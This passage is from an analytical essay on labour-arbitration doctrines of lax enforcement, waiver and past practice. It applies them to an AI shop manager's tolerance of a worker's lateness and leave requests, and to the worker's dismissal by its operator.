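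If an employer has enforced a rule laxly, the answer to the question on forewarning may be "no" because its behaviour has contradicted its warning. The answer on even-handedness may also be "no" because the worker it finally punishes did the same as many others. Under a note to the even-handedness question, a lax employer can correct this in the way Mittenthal described, by telling all employees beforehand that it intends to enforce the rules as written from now on.

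Enterprise Wire had warned the worker, known only as X, repeatedly before dismissing him. He joined in April 1965. In June, a foreman spoke to him about absences and put a memo in his file. In July, X received a written warning and a one-day suspension for missing two days without notifying the company. In September, he received another written warning and suspension, was put on probation for three months, and was told that his next warning for any reason would lead to "further action". In October, the company found that he was failing to label coils of wire properly. A manager told him one evening that he would lose his job if the labels were missing in the morning, and the company dismissed him the next day. Daugherty upheld the dismissal and found the evidence that X had been warned especially strong.

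Daugherty's treatment of the company's booklet is less favourable to workers. The booklet described a sequence of three written notices within twelve months, and the union argued that X should have received three for the same offence. Daugherty replied that the company had issued those rules on its own and they were not part of the contract. The rules also didn't require the notices to concern the same offence. He had already relied on the booklet as evidence that X knew the rules. On this approach, an employer's handbook can count against the worker as a warning without limiting what the employer may do.

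Arbitrators disagree about how much weight Daugherty's seven tests deserve. Dunsford's *Arbitral discretion* calls them misleading and traces them to the railroad industry, where arbitrators did not hear the evidence afresh as they do elsewhere in the private sector. Labor Notes, a US publication for union activists, describes them as contradictory and not widely accepted. A lawyer who supported Dunsford proposed a simpler standard, under which a dismissal stands if a reasonable person, considering all the relevant circumstances, would find that the employee's conduct justified it. Months of ignored lateness would be a relevant circumstance under that standard too, so the argument from lax enforcement doesn't depend on the seven tests.

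### The KVP test

Canadian arbitrators have a test designed for rules that an employer makes alone, which is closer to what Luna did. It comes from a 1965 award in a dispute between the Lumber and Sawmill Workers' Union and the KVP company. To support discipline, such a rule must meet six conditions:

1. It must be consistent with the collective agreement.
2. It must be reasonable.
3. It must be clear and unequivocal.
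4. The employer must have brought it to the employee's attention before acting on it.
5. If the employer uses the rule as a basis for dismissal, it must have told the employee that a breach could lead to dismissal.
6. The employer must have enforced the rule consistently from the time it introduced it.

Under the last condition, a rule's force depends partly on how consistently it has been enforced. A company can't write a strict rule, ignore it for a year and then rely on its wording. In practice, an employer can revive a neglected rule by giving clear notice and enforcing it from then on, although the condition, read literally, would rule this out if the rule was neglected at the start. If a lateness rule fails the test, the employer can still discipline a worker for being late, but it has to show that the discipline was justified without relying on the rule.

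A consistently enforced rule can be upheld even when it has little else in its favour. In the award *City of Worcester and NAGE, Local 495*, Hatfield (2020) considered an unwritten rule that a garage director in Massachusetts had introduced by himself in 2005. Anyone who took time off was not called for overtime until they had worked another full shift. One mechanic took four hours of leave on a Friday afternoon and missed 21 hours of overtime during a snowy holiday weekend. The rule had saved the garage three phone calls a day, or an estimated nine minutes. Hatfield acknowledged that the harm was out of proportion to the benefit, but ruled for the city because the garage had applied the rule consistently since 2005 and the staff knew about it. The case was about overtime rather than discipline, but Luna's written rule, though more sensible, lacked the consistent enforcement that saved this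 one.

### When the employer's mistakes helped the worker

A recent attendance award favored the employer despite years of uneven enforcement. *Firestone Building Prods. Co* (Areheart, 2023) concerned a roofing-materials worker whom the company had dismissed in August 2021 for repeated absence. Under the company's attendance program, a worker received counselling after four unexcused absences in six months. Each further absence within six months of the last step led to the next one: a written warning, a written reprimand, a final written warning and then termination.

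Firestone had not followed its own disciplinary sequence. It counselled the worker in January 2019, and he missed work without an excuse on 5 April, 27 April and 14 June. Those absences could have taken him to the final written warning. His next one, on 3 August 2019, fell well within six months and would have meant termination. Instead, the company says it counselled him again that December, though it had no record of doing so and he didn't recall it. By Areheart's count, the worker had 27 unexcused absences in about three years, under a program that allowed termination after eight.

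The union argued that the company had applied its policy inconsistently and inaccurately. Areheart agreed that there seemed to have been errors, but thought they were harmless because they had helped the worker, who would have lost his job two years earlier under strict enforcement. In a footnote, Areheart noted that one could argue the errors weren't harmless because they suggested that the company had waived its rights. The union hadn't made that argument, and Areheart declined to make it for them.

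The footnote's word "harmless" is right if the steps of a disciplinary program are only punishments, since skipping a punishment hurts nobody. But a warning also gives the worker a chance to change. Firestone relied on this point when it cited the worker's next six months without an unexcused absence as evidence that the December 2019 counselling had taken place. If counselling worked that well, the written warnings he never received in 2019 might have worked too.

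The waiver argument would still have been hard to win. In 2021 the company put the worker back into the program and gave him a written reprimand, then a written final warning. He refused to sign either but didn't file a grievance over them. The absence that ended his job came nearly twelve weeks after the one that led to the final warning. Whatever he had been entitled to assume in 2019, by the summer of 2021 he had good reason to know that the company was counting his absences.

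### What employers say in reply

An employer accused of neglecting a rule will often say that it had a good reason to be lenient to one person, and Mittenthal accepted this argument. He imagined a plant that had suspended several long-serving employees for fighting and then dismissed a new recruit who started a fight without provocation. The earlier leniency did not prevent the dismissal, because the reason for that leniency didn't apply to the recruit. Quoting a fellow arbitrator, Benjamin Aaron, he wrote that what matters is the cause of an apparent inconsistency rather than the inconsistency itself.

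This reply is awkward for Andon Labs. A human manager could say that the worker had a sick child in May, or that new staff get a month to settle in. Andon Labs points to the lost handbook. That may explain why Luna let eleven late arrivals pass, but it isn't a reason to treat them differently from later ones.

Employers also reply that they can't condone misconduct they don't know about. The Ontario court in *McIntyre v. Hockin* required full knowledge of the misconduct, and St. Antoine puts the burden of proving condonation on the employee. Security cameras complicate this for an AI manager. It would be hard to argue that Luna condoned a late arrival if the footage was never examined, but Luna clearly knew about the lateness if it answered the worker's apology. TechFeed says Luna silently let the eleven unrecorded late arrivals go, which suggests that it was aware of them.

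Finally, some misconduct is serious enough that no one needs a warning. Daugherty's examples were insubordination, theft and coming to work drunk. An employer can dismiss the first thief it catches. But arbitrators expect progressive discipline for ordinary lateness, usually with warnings before suspensions and suspensions before dismissal.

Andon Labs might therefore have had a better case if it had relied less on lateness and more on the worker's other conduct. For both the snack run and the trip that drew the reply "STOP", the worker had a clear instruction at the time and no friendly message to cite against it. But Luna had first approved the snacks, the sums were probably small, and no penalty seems to have followed. St. Antoine notes that a small theft may justify immediate dismissal at a retailer with a well-known zero-tolerance policy, but only a warning elsewhere. Andon Market isn't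 known to have had such a policy.

### Ending a policy in California without a union

None of these awards binds an at-will employer such as Andon Labs. The closest California authority is *Asmus v. Pacific Bell*, which the state's Supreme Court decided in 2000. In 1986, Pacific Bell had adopted a policy of finding new positions for managers whose jobs disappeared, as long as no change materially affected its business plan. In 1991, the company announced that it would end the policy the following year. Sixty former managers sued, arguing that the company couldn't withdraw the promise while the condition still held.

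The court ruled for the company by four votes to three. It held that an employer may end a policy that it adopted on its own and that has no fixed end date, even if the policy has become part of the employment contract. The employer must have kept the policy in force for a reasonable time, must give reasonable notice, and must not interfere with benefits that employees have already earned. Employees accept the new terms by continuing to work after the notice.

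*Asmus* concerned a promise to employees, whereas an attendance rule mainly places a duty on them. But Luna's rule also protected the worker, because it required a written warning before termination. If that step had become part of the employment contract, Andon Labs could have removed it by telling the staff and giving them reasonable notice. Instead, Luna stopped using the rule and staff got no notice, so the lapse would not have removed the worker's right to a warning. An employer that lets such a rule lapse could therefore weaken its power to punish lateness and still owe the worker a warning.

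This contract claim would be hard to win. Many US handbooks state that they don't change at-will employment, and a sentence saying that repeated lateness *can* lead to termination doesn't rule out termination for other reasons. The case is more useful as a guide to good practice. Even in a state where employers may dismiss at will, the court allowed employers to change a contractual policy only with reasonable notice. Arbitrators also require such notice before an employer revives a neglected rule.

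### Would Luna's dismissal have survived an arbitration?

If the staff at Andon Market had had a contract that required just cause, Andon Labs would have had to prove that it had cause to dismiss the worker and that the penalty was appropriate.

Daugherty's question about forewarning would have been the biggest obstacle to discipline. No published account shows whether the worker received a copy of the handbook, and Daugherty required actual communication. If the worker did receive one, they knew the attendance rule and its penalties, but also that eleven late arrivals had passed without comment. On those facts alone, Mittenthal's reasoning applies more strongly than in his own example, because his managers had only kept quiet, while 凤凰网 reports that Luna offered reassurance.

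A written warning could reverse that conclusion, but accounts conflict on whether there was one. A picture caption in Ynetnews states that the dismissal followed a formal warning, and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* also reports that staff told Luna about earlier warnings.

The date of any warning matters as much as its existence. If Luna or a colleague issued one in May and Luna then responded cheerfully to two more months of lateness, the worker had reason to think the warning would not be enforced either. If the warning came in July and the worker was late again the next week, the case looks much more like *Enterprise Wire*, where each repeated absence had brought a written warning and a suspension. Andon Labs has logs of its conversations with Luna, so it could presumably check whether and when a warning was given. Arbitrators seldom have such records. Mittenthal complained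 that plants rarely kept records of past practice for long, so he had to rely on witnesses who remembered only the occasions that suited their side.

It is easier to see that the rule was reasonable, since any retailer may expect its staff to open the shop on time. When the worker arrived 68 minutes late for a solo shift, the shop opened 68 minutes late.

The investigation is harder to judge. Luna reviewed the worker's history before recommending dismissal, and Daugherty had accepted that Enterprise Wire didn't need to look further into absences it had already documented. But Luna's rule covered only unexcused lateness, so someone should have asked the worker why they were late. There is no account of anyone asking during the July review.

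Daugherty also wanted a detached, more senior official to make the decision, and he did not allow the judge to also be a witness. Luna had written the rule, kept the incomplete log and assessed the evidence. The people who reviewed its recommendation had already asked whether the worker was the right fit. Strictly applied, this test would count against Andon Labs. But according to Labor Notes, most arbitrators reject his insistence on a detached investigator, so this flaw alone would probably not save the worker's job.

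Luna's log covers only six of the seventeen instances of lateness, so the company would have to prove the other eleven from messages, camera footage or the shop's opening times.

Luna and Mona had responded to 27 unexcused late arrivals without issuing a formal warning. This suggests the attendance rule was unenforced for everyone, although it isn't clear how many of those late arrivals involved other people at the San Francisco shop. Andon Labs is also not known to have told staff that it was about to start enforcing the rule, a step Daugherty's note recommends. The dismissed worker may have been the first person to face any consequence under it.

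The remaining question is whether the penalty was justified. Being late for almost three-quarters of all shifts is a terrible record, and the worker had no long service to weigh against it. Andon Labs could borrow Areheart's reasoning and say that Luna's mistakes had only helped the worker, who kept the job longer than a stricter manager would have allowed. But the worker had been on time for just six shifts, so the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift. If those first three fell within 30 days, a prompt warning would have given the worker at least fourteen more shifts to improve, a chance that Luna's leniency took away.

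The KVP test would give a similar result. The rule was reasonable and mentioned termination, but the word "unexcused" was not very clear, and Luna had rarely, if ever, enforced the rule since it was introduced. A Canadian arbitrator would probably have set the handbook aside and asked whether the lateness justified dismissal by itself, given everything Luna had told the worker.

An arbitrator would probably have upheld the dismissal if the worker had received a clear written warning and then been late again. Without a warning, the arbitrator would more likely have reduced the penalty, perhaps by reinstating the worker without back pay and with a final warning. The published accounts don't make clear which of these happened.

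### Was Luna's first answer better?

Luna's first proposal, a warning of some kind, may have been the better answer under the doctrine of lax enforcement, even though it could look like one more sign of softness.

If nobody had given the worker a real written warning, dismissal skipped the only intermediate step in Luna's own rule, and the worker should have received a warning instead. Even a plain verbal warning that further lateness could lead to dismissal would have made it clear that the tolerant period was over. A written warning would have been better, because the handbook called for one and it would have left a record.

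The answer changes if the worker had recently received a written warning. A verbal warning would then have been a step backwards, and the worker could reasonably have concluded that the written one wasn't serious. Dismissal would have been defensible, though rather quick by the standards of *Enterprise Wire*, where X had served two suspensions first.

Luna's other suggestion, a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan, would have been reasonable whether or not the worker had already received proper notice. If the worker had received none, the warning would have provided it. Otherwise, the worker would have had one more chance than necessary. An employer that can't be sure what its manager has told an employee should prefer that option, and the gaps in Luna's records gave Andon Labs reason to be unsure.

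Luna was right to change its mind if the staff's statement about earlier warnings was accurate and the warnings were recent. But if the "warnings" were friendly chats about punctuality, Luna gave up a sound proposal because of a description it could have checked against the messages.

### Can an employer waive a rule that its manager has forgotten?

Luna's lost handbook makes the doctrine of waiver hard to apply. If waiver is the intentional surrender of a known right, a manager who has forgotten the rule doesn't seem to be surrendering anything. Andon Labs could argue that Luna never chose to excuse the lateness, and that the company shouldn't lose its right to insist on punctuality because of a technical fault.

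One answer is that the right to discipline belonged to Andon Labs, not Luna, and Andon Labs had the handbook in its files the whole time. If a human supervisor forgot a policy, few arbitrators would accept the employer's claim that it didn't know its own rules. That excuse is, if anything, weaker when the supervisor is software, because the company chose the memory system that failed.

That argument shows that the company knew the rule, but not that it intended to give it up. Andon Labs never decided to abandon punctuality, and there is no sign that its staff were following each late arrival as it happened. The company would have a respectable defence under a strict definition of waiver.

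That defence would be weaker than it might seem, because the worker has other arguments that don't depend on what the manager intended. Condonation requires knowledge of the misconduct, and Luna could know that someone was 20 minutes late without knowing that its handbook covered lateness. Areheart also mentioned estoppel in a footnote, which prevents a party from going back on a position after leading someone else to rely on it. A worker who took the later bus because the boss had said not to worry has relied on that message, even if the boss had forgotten the rule.

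Lax enforcement depends least on the manager's state of mind. In Mittenthal's plant, it makes no difference whether the supervisors ignored lateness out of kindness or because none of them had read the rule book in years, because the employees saw the same behaviour and drew the same conclusion either way.

This is less harsh than it may seem on an employer whose agent has made an honest mistake. Andon Labs wanted a punctual shop, and the worker can hardly have thought that being late for most shifts was good conduct. But the employer can restore the attendance rule from a given date with one message to staff, and it loses only the power to punish lateness it had already let pass. The worker can't clear up the misunderstanding, because only the employer can find out that its manager has forgotten the rule.

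## When does repeated leniency become something workers can insist on?

An employer that has not been enforcing a rule can usually revive it by giving notice. But workers sometimes claim that the leniency has become part of the job, so notice alone can't end it. Suppose an employee at Andon Market asks on a Thursday for Friday off. Luna and Mona have approved the last 26 leave requests, but Luna refuses this one. The question is whether the earlier approvals were only favours or gave the employee a right to the day off.

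Labour arbitrators decide such questions under the doctrine of past practice. Mittenthal defined a practice as the understood and accepted way of doing things over an extended period. He drew on Sylvester Garrett, a steel-industry arbitrator, who wrote in 1953 that managers or employees don't create a practice just by doing something once or several times. The people involved must regard it as the normal and proper response to a recurring situation.

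### What turns a habit into a practice

Mittenthal looked first for clarity and consistency. Conduct doesn't qualify as a practice if it is vague, or if people have contradicted it as often as they have followed it. Twenty-six approvals out of 26 is perfectly consistent, but he also warned against confusing a practice with its results. He imagined a plant that had two crews of electricians and always gave overtime to the crew already working on the job. Over the years the crews happened to get about the same amount. That didn't create a practice of equal overtime, because the equality was only a side effect.

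The 26 approvals could also be a side effect of judging each request on its merits. If Luna and Mona did that and all 26 requests were reasonable, their practice was to consider requests, and workers can't insist on approval. Seven requests came with less than 48 hours' notice and reportedly left the store closed. These are better evidence of a practice of always agreeing, because a manager who was weighing requests would probably have refused some of them, but seven is far fewer than 26.

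The tolerance of lateness was less uniform, since Luna recorded six of the 17 late arrivals. If those entries stayed in a log that staff never saw, they wouldn't have changed what staff understood. If Luna told the worker about each one, it responded to about a third of the late arrivals and let the rest pass. If The Next Web is right that Luna issued progressive warnings for months, the only consistent practice was that lateness led to nothing worse than a warning.

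A practice must also be long-standing and repeated. Mittenthal thought no formula could fix how long or how often, but one example he discussed lasted five years. Andon Market had been open for less than four months when the worker was dismissed. Seventeen late arrivals in that time is a lot of repetition, but they all involved one employee and one manager, and what Luna tolerated from one person may not have been the custom of the shop.

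The next criterion is acceptability, which means that employees and supervisors both know about the conduct and regard it as the correct way to handle the situation. Long silence can be enough to show this, while constant complaints suggest the opposite. The leave approvals fit this criterion well, because the staff asked and the agents agreed. The lateness is a weaker case because Luna's own handbook treated it as misconduct. In Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), a colleague also described the dismissed worker as unreliable, which suggests that the colleague did not see the lateness as accepted practice.

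Even a genuine practice may apply only in the circumstances in which it arose. In one of Mittenthal's examples, a way of assigning work had developed to meet the needs of the night shift, so the day shift couldn't claim it. In another, employees in one department had always done certain extra work at overtime rates, but only while the whole plant was on a 40-hour week. When the plant went down to 32 hours, the employer shared that work with other departments. Mittenthal would have read the practice narrowly and sided with the employer unless there was evidence that it had a broader purpose. Luna approved leave in the opening months of a shop that had yet to make a profit. Closing such a shop on a quiet day in May costs little, so those approvals are poor evidence of what staff could expect in the week before Christmas.

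Finally, Mittenthal asked about mutuality, meaning whether the practice came from a joint understanding or from choices the employer made without intending any commitment. How much this matters depends on what the worker wants to use the practice for.

### Four things a practice can do

The least controversial use of past practice is to clarify ambiguous words. Mittenthal imagined a contract that promised extra pay for "any work over eight hours in a day". An employee works from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. on Monday, then from 6 a.m. to 2 p.m. on Tuesday. If "day" means a calendar day, he has worked eight hours on each and earns no overtime. If it means the 24 hours from his usual starting time, Monday's "day" runs until 8 a.m. on Tuesday and contains ten hours of work, so he is owed two hours of overtime. How the plant has paid for such shifts in the past is the best evidence of what the negotiators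 meant.

A practice can also give general terms such as "just cause" a specific meaning, as it did in the plant that overlooked a few minutes' lateness.

Using a practice to modify words that seem clear is much more contentious. Benjamin Aaron proposed a test case in 1955. A contract said that seniority would govern "only" promotions, downgrading, layoffs and transfers, but the company also assigned overtime by seniority for five years before it stopped. On the usual reading of contracts, the company would win because of the word "only". Aaron argued that the negotiators might never have thought about overtime, or might have copied the clause from another contract, in which case the five years of practice were a better guide than the word. Mittenthal largely agreed, provided the evidence was strong enough to show that both sides had in effect agreed to the change.

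The most ambitious use of past practice is to create an obligation that the contract doesn't mention. Arbitrators stopped employers from ending paid lunch periods, washing-up time, free milk and cheap electricity for employees' homes. They reasoned that no contract can contain every rule of a working community, and that negotiators know the plant's practices, so if they sign without objecting to one, they have presumably accepted it.

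The worker has an easier legal argument for the lateness than for the leave, even though being late sounds like a weaker thing to claim than a day off. The worker could argue that Luna clarified the handbook's ambiguous word "unexcused" in practice, by treating any late arrival that came with an apologetic message as excused. No known leave policy exists for the 26 approvals to clarify, so a right to leave on request would have to be a separate obligation, which is the hardest kind to establish.

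At best, though, the worker would get a generous reading of "unexcused", and even that would be hard to stretch to cover arriving 68 minutes late for a shift worked alone.

The worker would also struggle to argue that Luna's leniency had repealed the clear part of the rule, which prescribed a formal warning. John Hogan, an economist who commented on Mittenthal's paper, thought that a party that fails to enforce a clear contract right normally keeps both the right and the power to enforce it later. A company may have held back to preserve good relations. But arbitrators defer to clear contract language largely because two sides negotiated it. Luna wrote its handbook alone, so arbitrators would have less reason to defer to its wording.

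### Present ways and prescribed ways

If a practice can become an obligation because nobody raised it in bargaining, almost anything a company habitually does might become permanent. To limit this, some arbitrators enforced only practices about "major" conditions of employment, and others distinguished employee benefits from basic management functions. Mittenthal found both tests too easy to manipulate, because an arbitrator could decide who should win and then choose the label to match. The number of workers on a machine, for example, could be called a management function because it concerns how the plant is run, or an employee benefit because it affects whether someone has a job.

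He preferred a distinction that Harry Shulman had drawn in 1952 as umpire, or permanent arbitrator, under the contract between Ford and the United Automobile Workers. Shulman held that a practice based on mutual agreement may be changeable only by mutual agreement. The practice is binding because of the agreement, regardless of its age. Other practices arise by chance, or because managers found them convenient at the time. Shulman called these "merely present ways, not prescribed ways, of doing things", and managers may change them as freely as they adopted them. Otherwise, he wrote, the two sides would negotiate details with great effort while accidentally committing themselves to things that might matter more.

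Shulman's description of methods that developed "without design or deliberation" fits Luna's replies to the late worker, because nobody decided that the shop would tolerate lateness. The leave approvals involved more deliberation, since Luna had to answer each request, but approving one Friday off isn't a promise to approve later ones.

Shulman's test is hard to apply because people rarely agree on a practice explicitly. In *The Ever-Present Past*, written 33 years after his original paper on the problem, Mittenthal (1994) explained that arbitrators were willing to infer mutual agreement from the parties' actions or from long acquiescence. He supposed they would infer it for a long-standing paid lunch period but not for a day shift that had always started at 8 a.m., and he expected serious disagreement over an annual Thanksgiving turkey. He also made an exception that would help the late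 worker. A practice used only to clarify an ambiguity or fill in a general term doesn't need mutual agreement, and its existence is often enough.

Leave on request is probably close to the turkey example. Staff value it, but deciding who is on duty, and whether the shop opens at all, is one of the most basic management functions. It helps the staff's case that Luna, as an AI manager, works largely by exchanging messages with them. Mittenthal noticed that companies were starting to hold wide-ranging discussions with employees outside formal negotiations, and he wasn't sure whether a practice that came out of such talks would count as mutually agreed. If Luna had written to an employee in May that short-notice leave was fine from now on, the employee would have something close to an express understanding, though no published message goes that far.

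### How a practice ends

An employer can drop a practice that is merely its present way of doing things whenever it likes. A practice that has become a separate obligation lasts for the life of the contract. To end it, the employer has to tell the union during the next negotiations that it no longer consents, and the union then loses the practice unless it gets it into the new contract. A practice that clarifies an ambiguous word in the contract is harder to end. An announcement isn't enough, because the word stays in the contract and keeps the meaning the practice gave it. The employer has to change the text or get the union's consent.

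If Luna's behaviour gave "unexcused" a meaning, announcing that the shop would now be strict about lateness might not be enough to change that meaning under a union contract. The handbook would need a new definition, such as one that excuses lateness only when the worker gives notice before the shift starts. Andon Labs has no union to negotiate with, so it could make that edit itself after giving workers reasonable notice.

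A practice can also end because the conditions behind it have changed. Mittenthal described crane operators who handled very hot materials and got extra breaks. The employer then installed air conditioning in one cab. That operator no longer needs the breaks if they were for the heat, but still does if they were for the concentration the job demands.

Replacing Luna's model shouldn't count as a change of conditions, even though the new model may be stricter and so, in one sense, remove the cause of the leniency. In Mittenthal's examples, the change is in the work. A plant would still be bound by a practice after promoting a stricter foreman, and by the same reasoning an operator should still be bound after installing a stricter model.

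The steel industry's contracts dealt with a similar problem by protecting "local working conditions", meaning established practices that gave employees more than the contract did. The protection lasted until the employer changed the basis for the practice. If new equipment reduced the work on a mill that had always had a crew of five, the company could cut the crew, but if it merely discovered that four people would always have been enough, it had to keep five. Mittenthal accepted that employers would sometimes have to live with their own mistakes.

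A lost handbook is much more like the wrong estimate than like new equipment. Under a steel contract, Andon Labs could not have ended an established benefit just by explaining that Luna had granted it in error. Short-notice leave could well have counted as a benefit, since the test was whether an ordinary employee would reasonably regard it as substantial. But the staff would also have had to show that the benefit was established, and four months is a weak basis for that.

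### Why the doctrine lost ground

By 1994, Mittenthal no longer thought past practice was among the most commonly used aids to interpreting a contract. Contracts had grown from 30 pages to 100, or from 50 to 200, and many old practices were now written down in them, so a dispute over overtime, for example, was now decided by a clause instead of by what the plant had always done.

Employers had also used contracts to limit such claims. General Electric's contract with its electrical workers ruled out any implied obligations, so a ten-minute paid wash-up that the contract didn't mention was unlikely to survive. A car-parts maker went further and got the United Automobile Workers to agree that all customs not written into the contract were void. Over the previous decade, employers under pressure to cut costs had often agreed to leave wages and health benefits alone if unions gave up established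 practices.

Arbitrators had changed as well. In the early years, many thought the two sides could amend the contract through their conduct. Later, most took a more legal approach, in which clear contract language overrode a conflicting practice even if both sides had accepted it. Mittenthal admitted that he had expected the opposite.

An operator could copy the employers' remedy by stating in the handbook that the AI manager's repeated conduct creates no entitlement. That would probably defeat a worker's claim to be granted leave on request. It would do less about lateness, because workers still wouldn't know whether being late will lead to a warning.

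### When stricter enforcement requires bargaining

US labour law gives unionised workers some protection even if they can't prove a binding practice. Their employer must bargain with the union before making a significant change to their terms of employment. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that applies this law, held in *Hyatt Regency Memphis* (1989) that moving from lax to stricter enforcement of a rule can be such a change, even if the rule's wording stays the same.

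The Board applied the same principle in *Vanguard Fire & Supply* (2005), and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2006. In *Care One at New Milford* (2020), the Board gave employers more freedom to discipline individual workers without bargaining first, if the discipline is consistent with an established policy or practice. That ruling didn't overturn the older principle, but it lets a lax employer argue that its discipline followed the policy, even when the union can point to a more lenient practice. The Board's membership changes with the presidency, and it has reversed itself on related questions about past practice, so the principle may be less secure than its age suggests.

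An employer with a duty to bargain can normally go ahead with a change if good-faith negotiations reach a deadlock, unless its contract with the union forbids the change. Unionised workers therefore get more protection than the notice that arbitrators require before renewed discipline, but less than if the employer couldn't end the practice without their consent.

Andon Market has no known union, so Andon Labs had no such duty. If there had been a union, the company would have argued that one dismissal after 17 late arrivals was a single decision rather than a new policy. The union would have answered that the two agents had taken a large step, from giving no formal warnings for 27 late arrivals to dismissing someone.

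The principle could also apply to decisions that operators now treat as purely technical. Suppose a unionised shop replaces its AI manager's model, and the new model issues warnings for lateness that the old one let pass. The handbook hasn't changed, but enforcement is stricter than it was the week before. Under the reasoning in *Hyatt Regency Memphis*, the union would have a fair argument that the employer should have bargained over the upgrade, or at least over its effects on discipline. It is unclear how the Board would rule.

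### Can an agent's habits bind the firm that runs it?

All of this assumes that Luna's conduct counts as Andon Labs' conduct. Alex Elson, a lawyer who also commented on Mittenthal's 1961 paper, pointed out that arbitrators used what foremen did, or failed to do, to interpret contracts the foremen had not helped negotiate. Companies regularly protested that a foreman had gone along with something without his superiors' authority or knowledge. Elson thought this raised difficult problems that seldom got attention.

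Mittenthal conceded in 1994 that his original paper had overlooked them. He reasoned that in a plant with 50 workers, the people responsible for the contract probably know about any practice and can't easily deny having agreed to it. In a plant with 5,000, practices are bound to develop that those people have never heard of. An agreement therefore binds only the parts of the company that the people who made it have authority over: "Department officials cannot bind the plant; plant officials cannot bind other plants." Anyone who claims that a practice covers a whole plant must at least show that plant-level representatives knew of it or should have known.

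The staff therefore can't add Luna's record to Mona's. The café in Stockholm and the shop in San Francisco are separate workplaces, and Mona's approvals at one don't commit Luna at the other. The published total of 26 approvals isn't broken down by site, so the run at either one may be much shorter.

Luna's role in the shop looks more like a plant manager's than a department foreman's. It hired the staff and set the opening hours, and in *On Running a Real Business* it reports approving changes to employees' schedules without prior human approval. The Star reports that its developer has promoted it as "the world's first AI store owner". An employee who asked Luna about Friday's shift had good reason to treat its answer as the company's.

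Dismissal was different, because humans made the final decision. Andon Labs meant its launch promise about livelihoods to protect staff from a harsh machine, but staff also knew from it that Luna's assurances about their jobs weren't final. Workers would therefore find it easier to hold Andon Labs to Luna's habits on schedules than to any impression Luna gave that no one would be fired for lateness.

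It is unclear whether Andon Labs knew about those habits. During the July review, its staff mentioned earlier formal talks with the worker, so someone there seems to have known about at least some of the problems, but they may not have known that Luna was letting most of the lateness pass. Luna said it raised broken tools and uncertain strategy with its human overseers. Its replies to a late employee fit neither category, so it had no obvious reason to report them.

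"Should have known" is a harder standard for an AI operator to escape. A company with thousands of workers can't listen to every conversation between a foreman and a crew, but Andon Labs keeps Luna's conversations and can search them. It has some excuse for not reading them all, because even at two dozen decisions a day, Luna would have made nearly 3,000 between the April opening and the end of July, and only 17 of them would have been replies to this worker's lateness. Not knowing about the short-notice leave would be harder to defend, because a shop that is closed when it should be open is easier to notice.

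A sensible rule would count an agent's habits as the firm's if the firm gave the agent final say over that kind of decision and either knew of the habit or could easily have discovered it. Luna's leave decisions probably meet both conditions, while its tolerance of lateness meets the second but only part of the first. Even if a habit counts as the firm's, the staff would still have to show that it had become a commitment.

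### Should an agent's habits count as commitments at all?

There is a good case that arbitrators shouldn't treat an AI agent's repeated leniency as a binding practice. When several foremen on different shifts handle something the same way for years, their agreement suggests a shared understanding, because people with different temperaments would otherwise have handled it differently. A single model giving the same answer 26 times is much weaker evidence of a shared understanding, because all 26 answers come from one disposition. Consistency is one of the main things arbitrators look for in a practice, but an agent can be consistent without anyone having understood or accepted the practice.

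Making leniency binding would also discourage it. Hogan warned that arbitrators who gave too much weight to practices that contradict the contract would promote rigid enforcement, which is not in anyone's long-run interest. An operator that expected each exception to become binding would instruct its agent to refuse short-notice leave from the first day.

Workers have another reason to be wary, because bad practices could become binding as well as good ones. The barista in Stockholm was wise to complain that Mona forgot his holiday requests. If he had put up with it long enough, an employer might have argued that he had accepted it as the way the café worked. Elson had heard unions explain such silences by saying that employees were afraid to file grievances or that their steward hadn't noticed the problem.

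Workers can reply that they made plans based on the agent's answers. Someone who knows that Luna always approves leave may take a second job with irregular hours, or agree to look after a relative on short notice. The firm can see whether the approvals come from a policy or from the model's tendency to agree, but workers can't. The firm also chose the agent and benefited from a contented staff while the approvals lasted. In Mittenthal's view, practices matter because they tend to show what employees and managers can reasonably expect of each other, and those expectations can be just as real when the manager is software.

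Workers at Andon Market had debatable grounds for expecting their AI supervisor's leniency to continue. The employee who called it "a damn near non-entity" in the interview with Pirate Wires probably didn't take its silence for company policy. But he might still have relied on an explicit approval, for example by booking a flight after it gave him a day off.

This kind of reliance justifies limited protection. If Luna has approved Friday off, Andon Labs shouldn't punish the employee for being absent that day, even if the approval was a mistake. If staff have arranged their lives around easy approvals, they should get enough warning to rearrange them. These protections don't give staff a right to easy approvals for as long as they work there. The employee who is refused on Thursday has probably lost a favour rather than a right, unless Luna had told them that short-notice leave would always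 be fine.

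## When is it unfair to apply one rule differently to different people?

The employee who can't have Friday off would have a different complaint if Luna had given the same day to a colleague who asked an hour later. The employee would only need to show that someone in the same position got a better answer, regardless of how long Luna had been approving leave or what the staff had come to expect.

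If a manager has never enforced a rule, the employer can fix this by announcing that the rule is in force. An announcement achieves little when the manager has enforced the rule against only some people, because everyone may already know that it is in force. Daugherty's seven tests cover both failures under even-handedness. A worker can show lax enforcement by pointing to their own history of unpunished lateness, but to show unequal enforcement they have to find another worker who was treated differently.

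The dismissed worker at Andon Market would have had trouble finding a colleague for comparison. If the two agents' total of 27 unexcused late arrivals includes the worker's 17, the other staff at the shop and the Stockholm café were late only ten times combined, so none of them had a similar record. If the total excludes those 17, a colleague may have been late often enough to compare, but nobody has published a breakdown.

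### Who is similar enough to compare?

Suppose a shop dismisses Ana for being late 12 times but gives Ben, who was late 11 times, a written warning. If Ana complains that this is unfair, lawyers call Ben her comparator. Her complaint is weaker if another difference between them could explain his lighter penalty. Ben may work in the stockroom, where a different rule lets him start at any time before ten. He may have been five minutes late each time, while Ana was an hour late. He may have eight years of good service or a different supervisor, or all his lateness may date from before the shop began to enforce its rule. A good comparator therefore matches on the rule, the conduct, the worker's record, the decision-maker and the period.

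The US Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal employees. It has rejected comparisons with employees who answered to different officials, had different responsibilities or had committed fewer offences. It also lets an employer defend a harsher penalty by showing that the earlier one was too lenient. In *Davis v. U.S. Postal Service*, an employee lost their job for making extremely hostile statements to a supervisor, while a manager who had also made hostile remarks kept theirs. The Board accepted the difference, partly because the manager's penalty had been too lenient.

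Any two workers differ in some way. If every difference counted, no worker could show unfair treatment by comparison with another, so arbitrators have had to decide which differences matter.

### The cause of an inconsistency

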